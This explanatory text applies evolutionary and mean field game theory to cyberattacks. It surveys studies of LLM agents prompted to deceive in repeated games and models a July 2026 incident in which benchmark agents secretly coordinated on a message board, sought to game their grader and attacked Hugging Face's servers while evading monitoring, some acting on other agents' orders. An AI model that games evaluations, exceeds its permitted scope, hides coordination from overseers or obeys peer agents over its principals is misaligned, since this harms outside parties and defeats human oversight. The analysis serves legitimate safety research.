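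Doubling every payment doubles both γ and L, which raises that limit only to 8.75%. Larger payments can never raise it above 10%, because they also increase the reward for manipulating the verdict. The remedy is to base the verdict on evidence the adviser didn't write, such as hidden tests or delivery records. Della Penna doesn't solve the problems of false identities and collusion, so a seller that can't influence the verdict through its own listing might still try under another name.

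## Populations of attackers and defenders that copy success

Some language models kept lying after a platform's penalties had made lying unprofitable, so a theory of their behaviour can't always assume that players work out their best response. In evolutionary games, players instead copy strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread. An attacker can play such a game just by reusing whatever worked on the last target.

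### Strategies that resist invasion

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary stability in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), which explained how an animal that could seriously injure its rival can benefit from holding back in fights. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, a small group using any other strategy earns less. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, split this into two conditions. Let E(s, t) be the payoff to a player using s against a player using t. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t,

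E(t, s) ≤ E(s, s)

and, whenever those two payoffs are equal,

E(t, t) < E(s, t)

The first condition makes s a best response to itself, as in a Nash equilibrium. The second applies when an invader does as well against s as s does against itself. In that case, s must do better against the invader than the invader does against itself.

Suppose sellers meet in pairs for ten rounds, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier for search manipulation. Some always attack, and others retaliate with grim trigger. The table gives the total payoff to the seller in each row.

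| | Against a retaliator | Against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 30 | 9 |
| Attacker | 14 | 10 |

If these are the only two strategies, both are evolutionarily stable. Retaliators earn more than attackers when they make up more than 1/17 (about 6%) of the population, and less when they are rarer. The starting mix therefore determines which strategy takes over.

Retaliation is no longer evolutionarily stable if some sellers use a third strategy of always holding back. These sellers earn 30 against retaliators and 30 against each other, the same as retaliators do, so the second condition fails. They can become common by chance, and attackers, who earn 50 from each of them, can then spread.

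### The replicator equation

Evolutionary stability doesn't specify how shares change over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied an equation for this. They assumed that the number of players using strategy i grows at a rate equal to its payoff Fᵢ. The whole population then grows at the average payoff F̄, so the share xᵢ of players using strategy i changes at the rate

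dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Taylor and Jonker had animals and their offspring in mind, but Hofbauer and Sigmund show that copying can lead to the same equation. This happens in a large population where players now and then compare themselves with a randomly chosen player and switch to that player's strategy only if it earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference.

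At a Nash equilibrium, every strategy in use earns the same payoff, so each strategy's share of the population stays constant. If the equilibrium is also evolutionarily stable, the shares return to it after a small disturbance. These results apply to a single population whose members play against each other, but attackers and defenders usually form two populations, which require different mathematics.

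### Attackers and inspectors in circles

In the inspection game, let a be the share of attackers who attack and q the share of defenders who inspect. Attacking earns 4 − 10q and staying away earns 0. Inspecting earns 10a − 1 more than not inspecting. The replicator equation for each population is then

da/dt = a(1 − a)(4 − 10q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(10a − 1)

Both rates are zero at the game's equilibrium, where a = 0.1 and q = 0.4. From any other starting mix of strategies, the shares circle that point in a closed loop, as in the earlier model of offenders and inspectors, because the quantity

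a(1 − a)⁹ q⁴(1 − q)⁶

never changes. If 30% of attackers attack and 40% of defenders inspect at the start, the attack rate swings between about 1% and 30%, and the inspection rate between 19% and 64%. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that under the replicator equation for two populations, a mixed equilibrium can never attract the shares around it.

The long-run averages do match the equilibrium. Dividing the first equation by a(1 − a) gives the rate of change of ln(a/(1 − a)), which equals 4 − 10q. Over one full loop, a returns to its starting value, so 4 − 10q averages zero and q averages 0.4. The same argument gives an average of 0.1 for a.

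The average rate of successful attacks also matches the equilibrium, at 60 per 1,000 rounds, but on the loop described above the rate peaks at about 190 per 1,000. A company that planned its staffing around the equilibrium would have the right annual budget but too few people during each wave of attacks.

Small changes in how players copy can stop the circling. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in games like this one, the equilibrium becomes stable if each imitator observes two or more others before choosing whom to copy. Mutation, meaning random changes of strategy, has a similar effect. If about 4% of players in each population switch at random during each loop, the shares spiral inward, halving their distance from the centre about every three loops, and settle with 9.9% attacking and 41% inspecting. By contrast, Taylor and Jonker found that a population that updates in separate generations,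 and so in large steps, can overshoot and move away from a state that would attract it under continuous change.

### When every player can attack and defend

In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) study a single population in which every agent decides both whether to attack others and whether to defend itself, giving four possible strategies. When two agents interact, each plays both attacker and target, and its payoff is the average of its results in the two roles.

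An attacker loses c by attacking and gains b if the attack succeeds. A target loses k by defending itself, which stops an attack with probability p. The target loses w if an attack succeeds, and gains g if it defends itself and avoids a breach.

| | Attacker's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an undefended target | b − c | −w |
| Attack on a defended target | b(1 − p) − c | pg − (1 − p)w − k |
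| No attack, defended target | 0 | g − k |
| No attack, undefended target | 0 | 0 |

Attacking a defended target stops paying when b(1 − p) falls below c, or equivalently when

p > 1 − c/b

With c = 0.45 and b = 1, the threshold is 0.55. Better defences raise p above the threshold, and more expensive attacks lower the threshold.

Attacks can persist above the threshold because some targets may be undefended. If a share d of targets has defences, an attack on a random target earns b(1 − pd) − c on average. At p = 0.7, an attacker loses 0.15 against a defended target but gains 0.55 against an undefended one. Random attacks therefore yield an average gain until about 79% of targets have defences. An attacker who could identify the undefended targets would gain even beyond that point.

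The model also makes defence unusually attractive. An agent that nobody attacks gains g − k if it defends itself, which is positive under Bashir and colleagues' assumptions, and nothing if it doesn't. Unlike the inspectors, these defenders have no reason to stop defending themselves when attacks become rare, so peace is easier to maintain.

### Copying in a finite population

Bashir and colleagues simulate 100 agents who copy each other at random. An agent with payoff f copies one with payoff f′ with probability

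1 / (1 + exp(−β(f′ − f)))

where β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, copying is a coin toss. As β grows, agents increasingly copy only those who earn more.

New strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over the population or dies out before the next arrives. The population therefore spends almost all its time in one of four states where everyone uses the same strategy. Bashir and colleagues calculate the chance that a single newcomer with a different strategy takes over in each state, and use these chances to work out the long-run share of time the population spends in each.

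Attacks can also persist by chance. With p = 0.7 and c = 0.45 again, every attack loses money on average if every agent has defences. But under the weak selection (β = 0.1) that Bashir and colleagues use for their main comparison, the formulas imply that the population still spends only about twice as long without attacks as with them, because copying among 100 agents is too noisy for such a small disadvantage to matter more.

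The paper illustrates the model with four sets of parameter values. Two of them violate its assumptions that an attack costs less than it can gain and that g is no larger than w.

| Attack cost (c) | Attack benefit (b) | Defence success (p) | Threshold | Strategy the payoffs favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | Attack, no defence |
| 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Attack and defend |
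| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | Defend only |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.14 | Defend only |

In the last two rows, an attack makes no profit even when it always succeeds, so the disappearance of attackers there doesn't show whether good defences are valuable. Both rows set g at 1.2 and w at 1. For the last row, Bashir and colleagues report that the population ends up neither attacking nor defending, because it no longer needs defences. Their payoffs don't support this result, because an agent gains 1.0 by defending against a peaceful opponent and 1.56 by defending against an attacker, before averaging over the two roles.

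### Neighbours on a grid

In a well-mixed population, any agent can meet any other. Bashir and colleagues compare this with a 100-by-100 grid on which agents interact with and copy only their four nearest neighbours. On the grid, peaceful defenders form clusters and prevail across a much wider range of attack costs and defence success rates than in the well-mixed population, where several strategies more often coexist.

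The payoffs explain how clustering could help. Suppose that everyone has defences and that, as in that comparison, c is 0.45 and p is 0.5, slightly below the threshold.

| | Meets a peaceful agent | Meets an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful agent | 0.300 | −0.200 |
| Attacker | 0.325 | −0.175 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a large well-mixed population, attackers always earn 0.025 more, so attacking spreads. On the grid, a block of peaceful agents can share a straight border with a block of attackers. A peaceful agent at the border has three peaceful neighbours and earns 0.7 in total, while the attacker facing it has three attacking neighbours and earns −0.2. Copying across the border therefore favours peace, even though attacking a defended target still earns more than leaving it alone. Biologists call this network reciprocity. Members of a cluster benefit from not attacking each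 other, since one agent's defences don't protect its neighbour.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the grid. The grid has 10,000 agents and the well-mixed population only 100, and chance matters less in larger populations. In a well-mixed population of 10,000, the two-to-one ratio calculated above for p = 0.7 would become near-certain peace. Agents on the grid also add up their payoffs from four neighbours instead of averaging them, which makes selection about four times as strong. A fair test would give the two populations the same size and strength of selection.

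In one of the grid experiments, the case where peaceful defenders take over almost completely also sets the cost of an attack equal to its benefit, at 0.7. On the grid, an attacker can reach only its neighbours. That may suit an infection spreading between connected machines, but an attacker who can send a prompt injection to any public address faces a population closer to the well-mixed one.

### Payoffs measured from language models

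Bashir and colleagues assumed their payoffs. Other researchers measure them by giving language models different dispositions in their prompts and recording what each type earns against every other type. They then put the results into the replicator equation. In these calculations, only the share of agents with each prompt changes, and the models themselves don't learn.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, did this with Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model. Agents played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a random error reversed 10% of their moves. Some agents were told to deceive, some to be benevolent, and some only to maximise their payoff. The researchers resampled their games 2,000 times to see how much the result depended on luck.

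Without communication, a population of payoff maximisers resisted invasion in 86% of the resamples and a population of deceivers in 26%. When agents could send messages, a benevolent population resisted invasion in 70% of the resamples, and deceivers died out. Messages helped honest agents recover from accidental defections. Payoff maximisers returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection 22% of the time, up from 9% without messages. Deceivers broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them.

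The same message channel helped deceivers in a second game, where four agents shared a supply of apples and some had to give up harvesting to clean up waste. A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents often promised to clean and then harvested. It earned 7.13 per round and the others 1.38 each, compared with 3.76 and 2.14 without messages. In a two-player game, a benevolent agent can refuse to cooperate with a cheat, but it can't clean for some members of a group and not others. These figures compare agents within one group, and they don't show whether deceivers would spread across many groups, because groups with too few cleaners lose their apples.

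In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played on its behalf and received the opponent's code as input. It also saw the opponent's previous program before writing each new one. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix, as it does for retaliators and attackers. In a game where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, pure payoff maximisers displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents. Transparency may have contributed little to cooperation here, because the programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when agents could learn from past results instead.

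Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models. Each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. In a simulated population of 12 agents, types that earned more tended to replace the others until only one type remained. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over in 500 runs with the simplest prompt. "Noise" means 10% of moves were reversed. The last row shows the aggressive type's chance of taking over if payoffs had no effect, which equals its starting share.

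| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggression did worse than chance everywhere in the table, though noise narrowed the gap for every model. With Claude's strategies, for example, cooperative agents averaged 1.89 per round against aggressive agents, which averaged 1.00 against each other. But when Claude criticised and rewrote its strategies first, the aggressive ones improved so much that an aggressive majority took over in 59% of cases instead of 12%.

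Zúñiga Bolívar describes the overall pattern as a cooperative bias in the models. Since the experiment called for equal numbers of each type, it measures how well cooperative strategies perform in this game and provides little evidence about which type a model would choose on its own.

Cooperative agents can also be eliminated when matches are likely to end soon. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between older language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, with the best performers gaining copies after each phase. In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. This corresponds to a discount factor of 0.25, below the 0.5 needed for the threat of retaliation to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96% of the time and was eliminated by the third of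 five phases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16.

When the chance of ending was 25%, the same models and strategies kept their original numbers throughout. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperative and exploitative play. Rounding may be partly responsible. Each strategy started with two copies and had to score about 12% above average to gain a third, so rounding erased smaller advantages after every phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

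### Selection and mutation in deployed software

Software agents don't have offspring, so selection has to work through the people and companies that run them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models 512 users who each choose an AI model and tell it to act either selfishly or for the group. Selection occurs because users compare results with a random peer and tend to copy the peer's setup if it is doing better. Mutation occurs when a user's setup changes at random. In each generation, each user's model and instruction each have a 0.25% chance of changing this way, which makes about 2.6 changes across the population.

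The agents played three games in which individuals gain by not contributing, or not holding back, while others do. The table gives the share of users who ended up with group-minded agents, and total payoffs on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Group-minded, groups of 4 | Group-minded, groups of 64 | Payoffs, groups of 4 | Payoffs, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
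| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Reaching a target to avert a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a stock that regrows | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. By chance, some groups of four contain only group-minded agents, and these agents do so well that other users copy them. A group of 64 almost never contains only group-minded agents. The payoffs in the first game also favor small groups. The fund doubles each contribution of 1 and divides it among the whole group, so a contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

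These results look very different from Zúñiga Bolívar's, although both studies used GPT-5.4 Mini. The main reason is probably that the games differ. In a two-person game, a player can punish an opponent who cheats, but an agent in an anonymous group of 64 sees only how many others cooperated, so it can punish a cheat only by hurting everyone.

Willis and colleagues caution that their users have no brand loyalty or switching costs and can see how well their peers are doing. Attackers and defenders often can't see this about their own peers. A company may hear about a competitor's breach but not about the attacks the competitor stopped, so it can't easily tell which defences to copy. Attackers who sell their methods have a reason to advertise successes and hide failures. Both populations may therefore copy the strategy that looks best, even when another earns more.

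The replicator equation also assumes that shares shift gradually as individuals copy each other, but a provider can update every customer's agent overnight. If the provider reacts to last month's attacks and attackers react to the update, the two populations change in large steps, and Taylor and Jonker found overshooting under that condition. A provider or attacker who plans for the other side's next move isn't copying success, so modeling that behavior requires large populations that look ahead.

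## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a mean field game

A mean field game models a large population whose members plan ahead instead of copying whatever has worked. Each player is too small to change the outcome alone, so it responds to the behaviour of the population as a whole. To find an equilibrium, an analyst guesses how that behaviour will change over time, works out each player's best response and adds the responses up. The guess is an equilibrium if the combined responses reproduce it. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed the theory in the mid-2000s, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines developed it independently in the same period.

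*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) uses a mean field game to model the cyberattack that AI agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026. Investigators had published when each agent joined, so Graber could compare the model with what more than a thousand agents did.

### The incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The company meant the agents to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 8 July they had an improvised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research,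 found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. Graber counts 684 attackers among the 1,206 agents in the report's agent-by-agent data.

The attackers took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the activity until 19 July. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

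Many of the agents came to the board because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Within hours, the agents had a shortcut that produced the correct answer to any task, but they still worried about the grader. According to the benchmark's published description, a correct answer counts only if the agent found it through the intended flaw, and the agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the grader checked this. OpenAI's own version of the grader never made that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

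### The belief at which attacking pays

Graber sets the value of a passing score at 1 and lets π be the probability an agent assigns to the grader checking how the agent got its answer. The agents believed that merely having seen the shortcut would count against them, so an agent that has seen it expects to pass only if there is no check, and its expected score is 1 − π. That score is better than the 0 an agent with an impossible task would otherwise get, but worse than the 1 an agent would get by solving its task honestly. This fits the finding that the board attracted mostly agents with hopeless tasks.

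Attacking offers a chance to make the shortcut answer pass even a strict grader, at some risk. The model describes that chance and that risk with five quantities:

- ψ is the rate at which a single attacker gains enough control over the record of its own work to be sure of passing.
- a is the rate at which a method that works for everyone would arrive if all the agents who ever joined the board attacked at once.
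- M is the number of agents on the board at a given moment, as a share of all who ever joined.
- ε is the weight, from 0 to just under 1, that an agent gives to the other agents' gains.
- η is the rate at which an attacker expects detection, which would leave it with a score of 0.

Consider an agent that attacks for a short time dt. With probability ψdt it secures its own answer, which raises its expected score from 1 − π to 1, a gain of π. It also speeds up the search for a shared method. If N agents ever joined the board, one attacker adds a/N to the rate at which the method arrives, and the method is worth π to each of the NM agents present. N cancels, and the attacker values this contribution at εaπM dt. Against these gains, the attacker loses its remaining 1 − π with probability ηdt. Attacking is worthwhile when

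π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η

which is the same as

π > η/(η + ψ + εaM)

Graber proves that if π is no higher than this threshold when the board is at its fullest, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody attacks. The table shows how the threshold depends on the other quantities.

| | ψ | Collective term (εaM) | η | Threshold for π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Agents care only about their own scores | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
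| Records ten times harder to alter | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 5/6 |
| Records nobody can alter | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Twice the expected rate of detection | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1/2 |

In the starting case, nobody attacks if π is 1/3 or less, and everyone eventually attacks if π is above 2/3. Between those values, an agent's choice can depend on how full the board is. For example, when the board is at half its peak level, the collective term is 0.15 and the condition requires a belief above 0.44.

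A more credible check encourages attacks, because an agent has nothing to gain from attacking if it is certain there is no check, and nothing to lose if it is certain there is one. In the inspection game, more inspection discouraged attacks. The result differs here because the attackers are after the evidence on which the check relies. They also had to guess at a rule they never learned, whereas attackers in security games know the probability of a check.

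In this model, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by convincing the agents that nobody would check, but the benchmark would then have been useless. Making its grader match the published description would not have helped, because only the agents' belief affects their decision. Graber's preferred remedy is a record that agents can't alter. As Graber concedes, this works almost by definition in the model, because the only benefit of an attack is a chance to change the record. The result is still useful because it holds for every π below 1 and every ε, and a developer can't easily measure either.

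Agents also choose when to attack. Each has a fixed amount of running time left, and an attacker in the model never stops. Let B be the left side of the first condition minus the right. If B stays constant and nobody else attacks, an agent with b hours left gains

B(1 − e^(−(ψ + η)b))/(ψ + η)

by attacking now instead of never. In the starting case, an agent with a belief of 1/2 has B = 0.1. With five hours left, attacking is worth about 0.26 of a passing score to it, including the value it puts on helping others.

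### Why the attack only looks like a bank run

On 11 July, almost every agent on the board joined the attack. This looked like a bank run, which depends on strategic complements, or actions that become more attractive as others take them. Each depositor who withdraws gives the rest more reason to withdraw before the money runs out.

In Graber's basic model, attacks are strategic substitutes, meaning that each additional attacker makes attacking less attractive. More attackers find a shared method sooner, and that method also helps agents that stayed out and took no risk. If the agent with five hours left has an ε of 0.9, attacking now is worth 0.26 to it when nobody else attacks, about 0.05 when 60% of the board attacks throughout that time, and slightly less than zero when the whole board attacks.

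Attacks can be complements rather than substitutes when π is low. But Graber searched 4,236 parameter combinations and found none with more than one equilibrium. Models of bank runs, by contrast, often have two equilibria, one in which everyone runs and one in which nobody does.

Agents can still join all at once, because they read the same news. If an agent posts a discovery that makes attacking more effective, ψ rises and the threshold falls for everyone. All the agents whose beliefs now exceed the threshold have a reason to join at the same time, without copying each other.

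### How the basic model compares with the record

From the afternoon of 9 July, about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking, and this share barely changed for 32 hours. It then rose to 92% during 11 July, with 100 agents joining in the busiest hour. Wijk and colleagues date the agents' first working access to Hugging Face accounts to the morning of 10 July, so the label "attacking" presumably also covers earlier preparation.

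Graber gave the model each agent's actual arrival and finishing times and searched for values of π, ψ, η, a and ε that would reproduce the attack. In the best fit, 54% of agents attack at some point, close to the actual 57%, and the share attacking passes one half at the same hour as it did in the real attack.

This version does not produce the plateau in any of the 3,454 combinations for which the calculation settled. Its agents all have the same belief and differ only in running time. The board's size was nearly constant during the plateau, so the same remaining running times would have favoured attacking throughout. For 22% of the board to be attacking at every moment, nearly every agent would then have to attack at some point in its run, and the total would be far too high.

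The basic model also puts too few agents in the attack late on 11 July, at 71% instead of 92%, and has too many join at once. It is also wrong about which agents attacked. Real attackers had a median of 26.2 hours left when they reached the board and the others had 6.8, compared with 18 and 14 in the model. Among agents that arrived shortly before or during the surge, the model gets the order backwards, with 11 hours for attackers and 45.5 for the rest, when the real figures were 18.6 and 3.1. In the model, a late arrival with a long run ahead stays out because it would still be running after most of the others had finished, with few agents left to help and the risk of detection still adding up. Most of the real agents in that position attacked.

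As a benchmark, Graber fitted an S-shaped curve that had three adjustable numbers and was not based on any theory. Its typical error in the cumulative share of attackers was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the basic model, which had five adjustable numbers.

### Where the discoveries come from

Graber next let the attackers make discoveries that raised ψ. This makes attacks partly complementary, since more attackers bring a discovery sooner and the discovery makes attacking more effective. With one possible discovery, about 9% of the parameter combinations had two equilibria. The fit hardly improved, and the discovery typically came 11 hours after the surge it was supposed to cause.

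If only attackers search, nobody can discover anything while nobody is attacking, so the prospect of a discovery can't start an attack. It can, however, keep one going at beliefs too low to have started it. A developer who wants to change agents' beliefs has to do so before the first attack. Allowing a series of discoveries didn't solve the timing problem. Agents that expected a breakthrough preferred to let others work for it, and ψ rose a median of 20 hours after the surge. A few versions seemed to match several features of the record when Graber calculated in one-hour steps, but those matches disappeared with shorter steps.

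From then on, Graber took the timing of the discoveries from the investigators' timeline, which lists six between the morning of 10 July and the afternoon of 11 July. Each discovery raises ψ at the hour it happened. These versions therefore describe how agents respond to discoveries but do not explain why the discoveries came when they did.

The table compares the record with representative results. Every model except the basic one takes the six discovery times as given. Times are in UTC, and the last column gives the ratio of the attackers' median running time on arrival to that of the other agents.

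| | Ever attacked | Share attacking during plateau | Half attacking by (11 July) | Share attacking late on 11 July | Most new attackers in an hour | Ratio of running times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 57% | 22% | 09:30 | 92% | 100 | 3.9 |
| Basic model | 54% | No plateau | 09:30 | 71% | 309 | 1.3 |
| Shared belief | 58% | No plateau | 11:30 | 100% | At least 260 | 3.7 |
| Shared belief, delayed news | 55–56% | No plateau | 10:30–11:30 | 88–90% | 55–85 | 3.3–3.7 |
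| Varied beliefs | 56–58% | 21–23% | 10:30–11:30 | 76–80% | 77–150 | 2.2–2.4 |
| Varied beliefs, no interaction | 58% | 21% | 11:30 | 83% | 117 | 2.9 |

With a shared belief, adding the discovery times gives about the right total, but partly by luck. In this version, nobody attacks before the fifth discovery, and every agent that is on the board then or arrives later attacks. That group contains 704 agents, or 58% of the population. Of these, 618 actually attacked, as did 66 of the 502 whose runs had already ended. The model therefore wrongly includes 86 agents and leaves out 66, so the errors nearly cancel. The same rule largely explains the improved ratio of running times, because agents with long runs were more likely to be there for the fifth discovery. Graber never fitted that ratio, but matching it is weak evidence about how the agents reasoned.

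If news of each discovery reaches agents after different delays, the surge spreads over several hours, as it does in the record. The row shown uses an average delay of eight hours. Delays can't create a plateau, because in these versions of the model no agent attacks before hearing the news that makes attacking worthwhile.

### Varied beliefs and the plateau

The plateau appears once agents differ in how strongly they believe in the check. In the version without interaction, a is 0, so no agent's attack affects another's payoff. Agents don't know when discoveries will come. They expect detection at a rate of 0.001 per hour, while ψ starts at 0.0001 and doubles with each discovery. The threshold is η/(η + ψ), and beliefs are spread around a median of 0.37. The table gives the thresholds and the share of agents whose beliefs exceed them, ignoring any incentive to wait for the next discovery.

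| Discoveries so far | Belief needed to attack | Agents above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 67% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 85% |

By this calculation, the first two discoveries, on 10 July during the plateau, would have added only about 7 percentage points, and the other four, on 11 July, nearly 60. About a fifth of the agents attack from the start because they are almost sure of a check, and about 15% never attack because they think one is very unlikely.

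This version's typical error is about 2 percentage points, half that of the S-shaped curve. It still has too few agents attacking late on 11 July. Raising that share to 92% requires more agents willing to attack, which makes the total too high. Graber tried 1,439 combinations of settings for the varied beliefs, and none matched the plateau, the total, the timing and the late share together, though the closest missed by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The fit might improve with a different spread of beliefs, or with a model in which attackers can stop, as 28 of the 684 did.

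In the best account of who joined and when, the agents respond to public news and not to each other, so the model is hardly a game. Graber acknowledges this, but argues that solving the full game revealed the thresholds and showed that the interactions could be left out.

### The coordinators outside the model

The agents that made the discoveries weren't typical of the crowd. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator sent about 10% of assignments on the board during its active periods. Nine of the 30 agents they sampled at random had received work traceable to that coordinator. Graber describes three groups: a dozen or so agents that made the breakthroughs and directed others, about a hundred that reproduced and packaged the results, and roughly 700 that used them and joined the attack.

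A mean field game suits only the last group. It assumes that players are interchangeable and that removing any one changes almost nothing. That is reasonable for one of 700 followers, but removing an agent that was about to make a breakthrough could have delayed or prevented the surge. Activity on the board fell sharply after the eleven most important coordinators had all finished their runs by early 12 July, but many other runs had also ended and the attack had revealed little about the grader, which may also have contributed to the drop.

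Mathematicians have studied mean field games with a "major player", whose choices affect the whole population. Graber suggests modelling the coordinators this way but hasn't done so. Until someone does, the model can't predict whether another group of agents would find a way into an outside company, or how soon.

### Fitting one event after the fact

Graber guarded against some of the dangers of explaining an event in hindsight by fixing in advance how closely the model had to match each feature of the attack, stating predictions before each refinement, and reporting the predictions that failed. But Graber designed every refinement to correct a failure on the same attack, and had no second attack on which to test the final version. With five or six adjustable parameters and six features to match, the model was likely to match some of them.

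The comparison with the S-shaped curve also favours the later versions, because they use the six discovery times and the curve doesn't. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule in which a fixed share of the agents present joins after each discovery. The choice of discoveries may also help the model. Graber points out that the discovery times and the joining times are separate data, but the investigators drew up their timeline after they knew how the attack had developed, so they may have been more likely to mark a discovery if a surge followed it.

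Different parameter values can give nearly the same predictions, so the fitted numbers are not measurements. In the version without interaction, the thresholds depend only on the ratio of ψ to η, so doubling both leaves them unchanged. In the basic model, when Graber changed π by a factor of 20 and adjusted η to match, the predicted total moved by only about 2 percentage points.

Measuring the agents' beliefs would be the most informative test. The varied-belief versions imply that about a fifth of the population was nearly certain of a check and that between a tenth and a fifth didn't believe in one. The public data contain only times, but the transcripts contain the agents' reasoning, so someone with access to them could look for this pattern.

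Another possible explanation is that agents attacked because other agents told them to. The investigators classified the motives of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. They found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, which supports Graber's account, but 25 were acting on a direct assignment from another agent. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it thought its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO". Graber proposes comparing agents with the same arrival time and remaining running time to see whether those with assignments attacked sooner or more often, but the public data don't record which agents received assignments.

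The record has weaknesses. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give their official period as starting on 26 June but say that virtually all the data they reviewed came from the later week. The investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and they relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Those agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. Such errors could make it unclear exactly when an agent joined, but they are less likely to have created the jump from 22% to 92%.

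### Joshua Gans's informal reading

The economist Joshua Gans treated the incident as a contest between attackers and defenders. In a newsletter post of 8 August 2026, which Graber quotes, he recommended honeytokens, which are decoy passwords or records that alert the defender when someone uses them. He argued that "their possible existence will make AI agents more cautious". His argument about incentives is informal, and he did not estimate how much caution a decoy would produce or how much would be enough.

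Graber's model gives a rough version of that calculation. Honeytokens raise η, and doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2, so agents with beliefs between those values no longer attack. But the model treats η as a known constant. Agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would probably lower their estimate of η, so decoys would have to occasionally catch an attacker to keep deterring others.

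Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, later analysed honeytokens formally. Suppose that an intruder gains 1 by using a genuine key and loses 1 by using a decoy. The intruder is willing to use an unchecked key as long as no more than half of the keys are decoys, so a defender who wants to catch intruders might make exactly half of them decoys. But checking is also most valuable at that share, because being able to tell the two kinds apart is worth d when the share of decoys, d, is below 1/2 and 1 − d when it is above. If a reliable check reduces the intruder's payoff by 0.3, the defender has to cut the share of decoys to 30% to make checking pointless. Gans also shows that making this reduction smaller can lower the number of alerts without reducing attacks on genuine keys, in which case few alerts would be poor evidence of safety.

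By the end of August, Gans was more worried. He had previously preferred to wait for evidence of serious harm from AI before acting, but *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) explains that the METR and Redwood report convinced him the evidence was here. He was most troubled that some agents had given up their own chances for the group, although nobody had knowingly given them a reason to. *Joshua Gans über den HuggingFace-Incident* (Weiß, 2026) quotes his conclusion: "I don't think we have a theory that can explain it."

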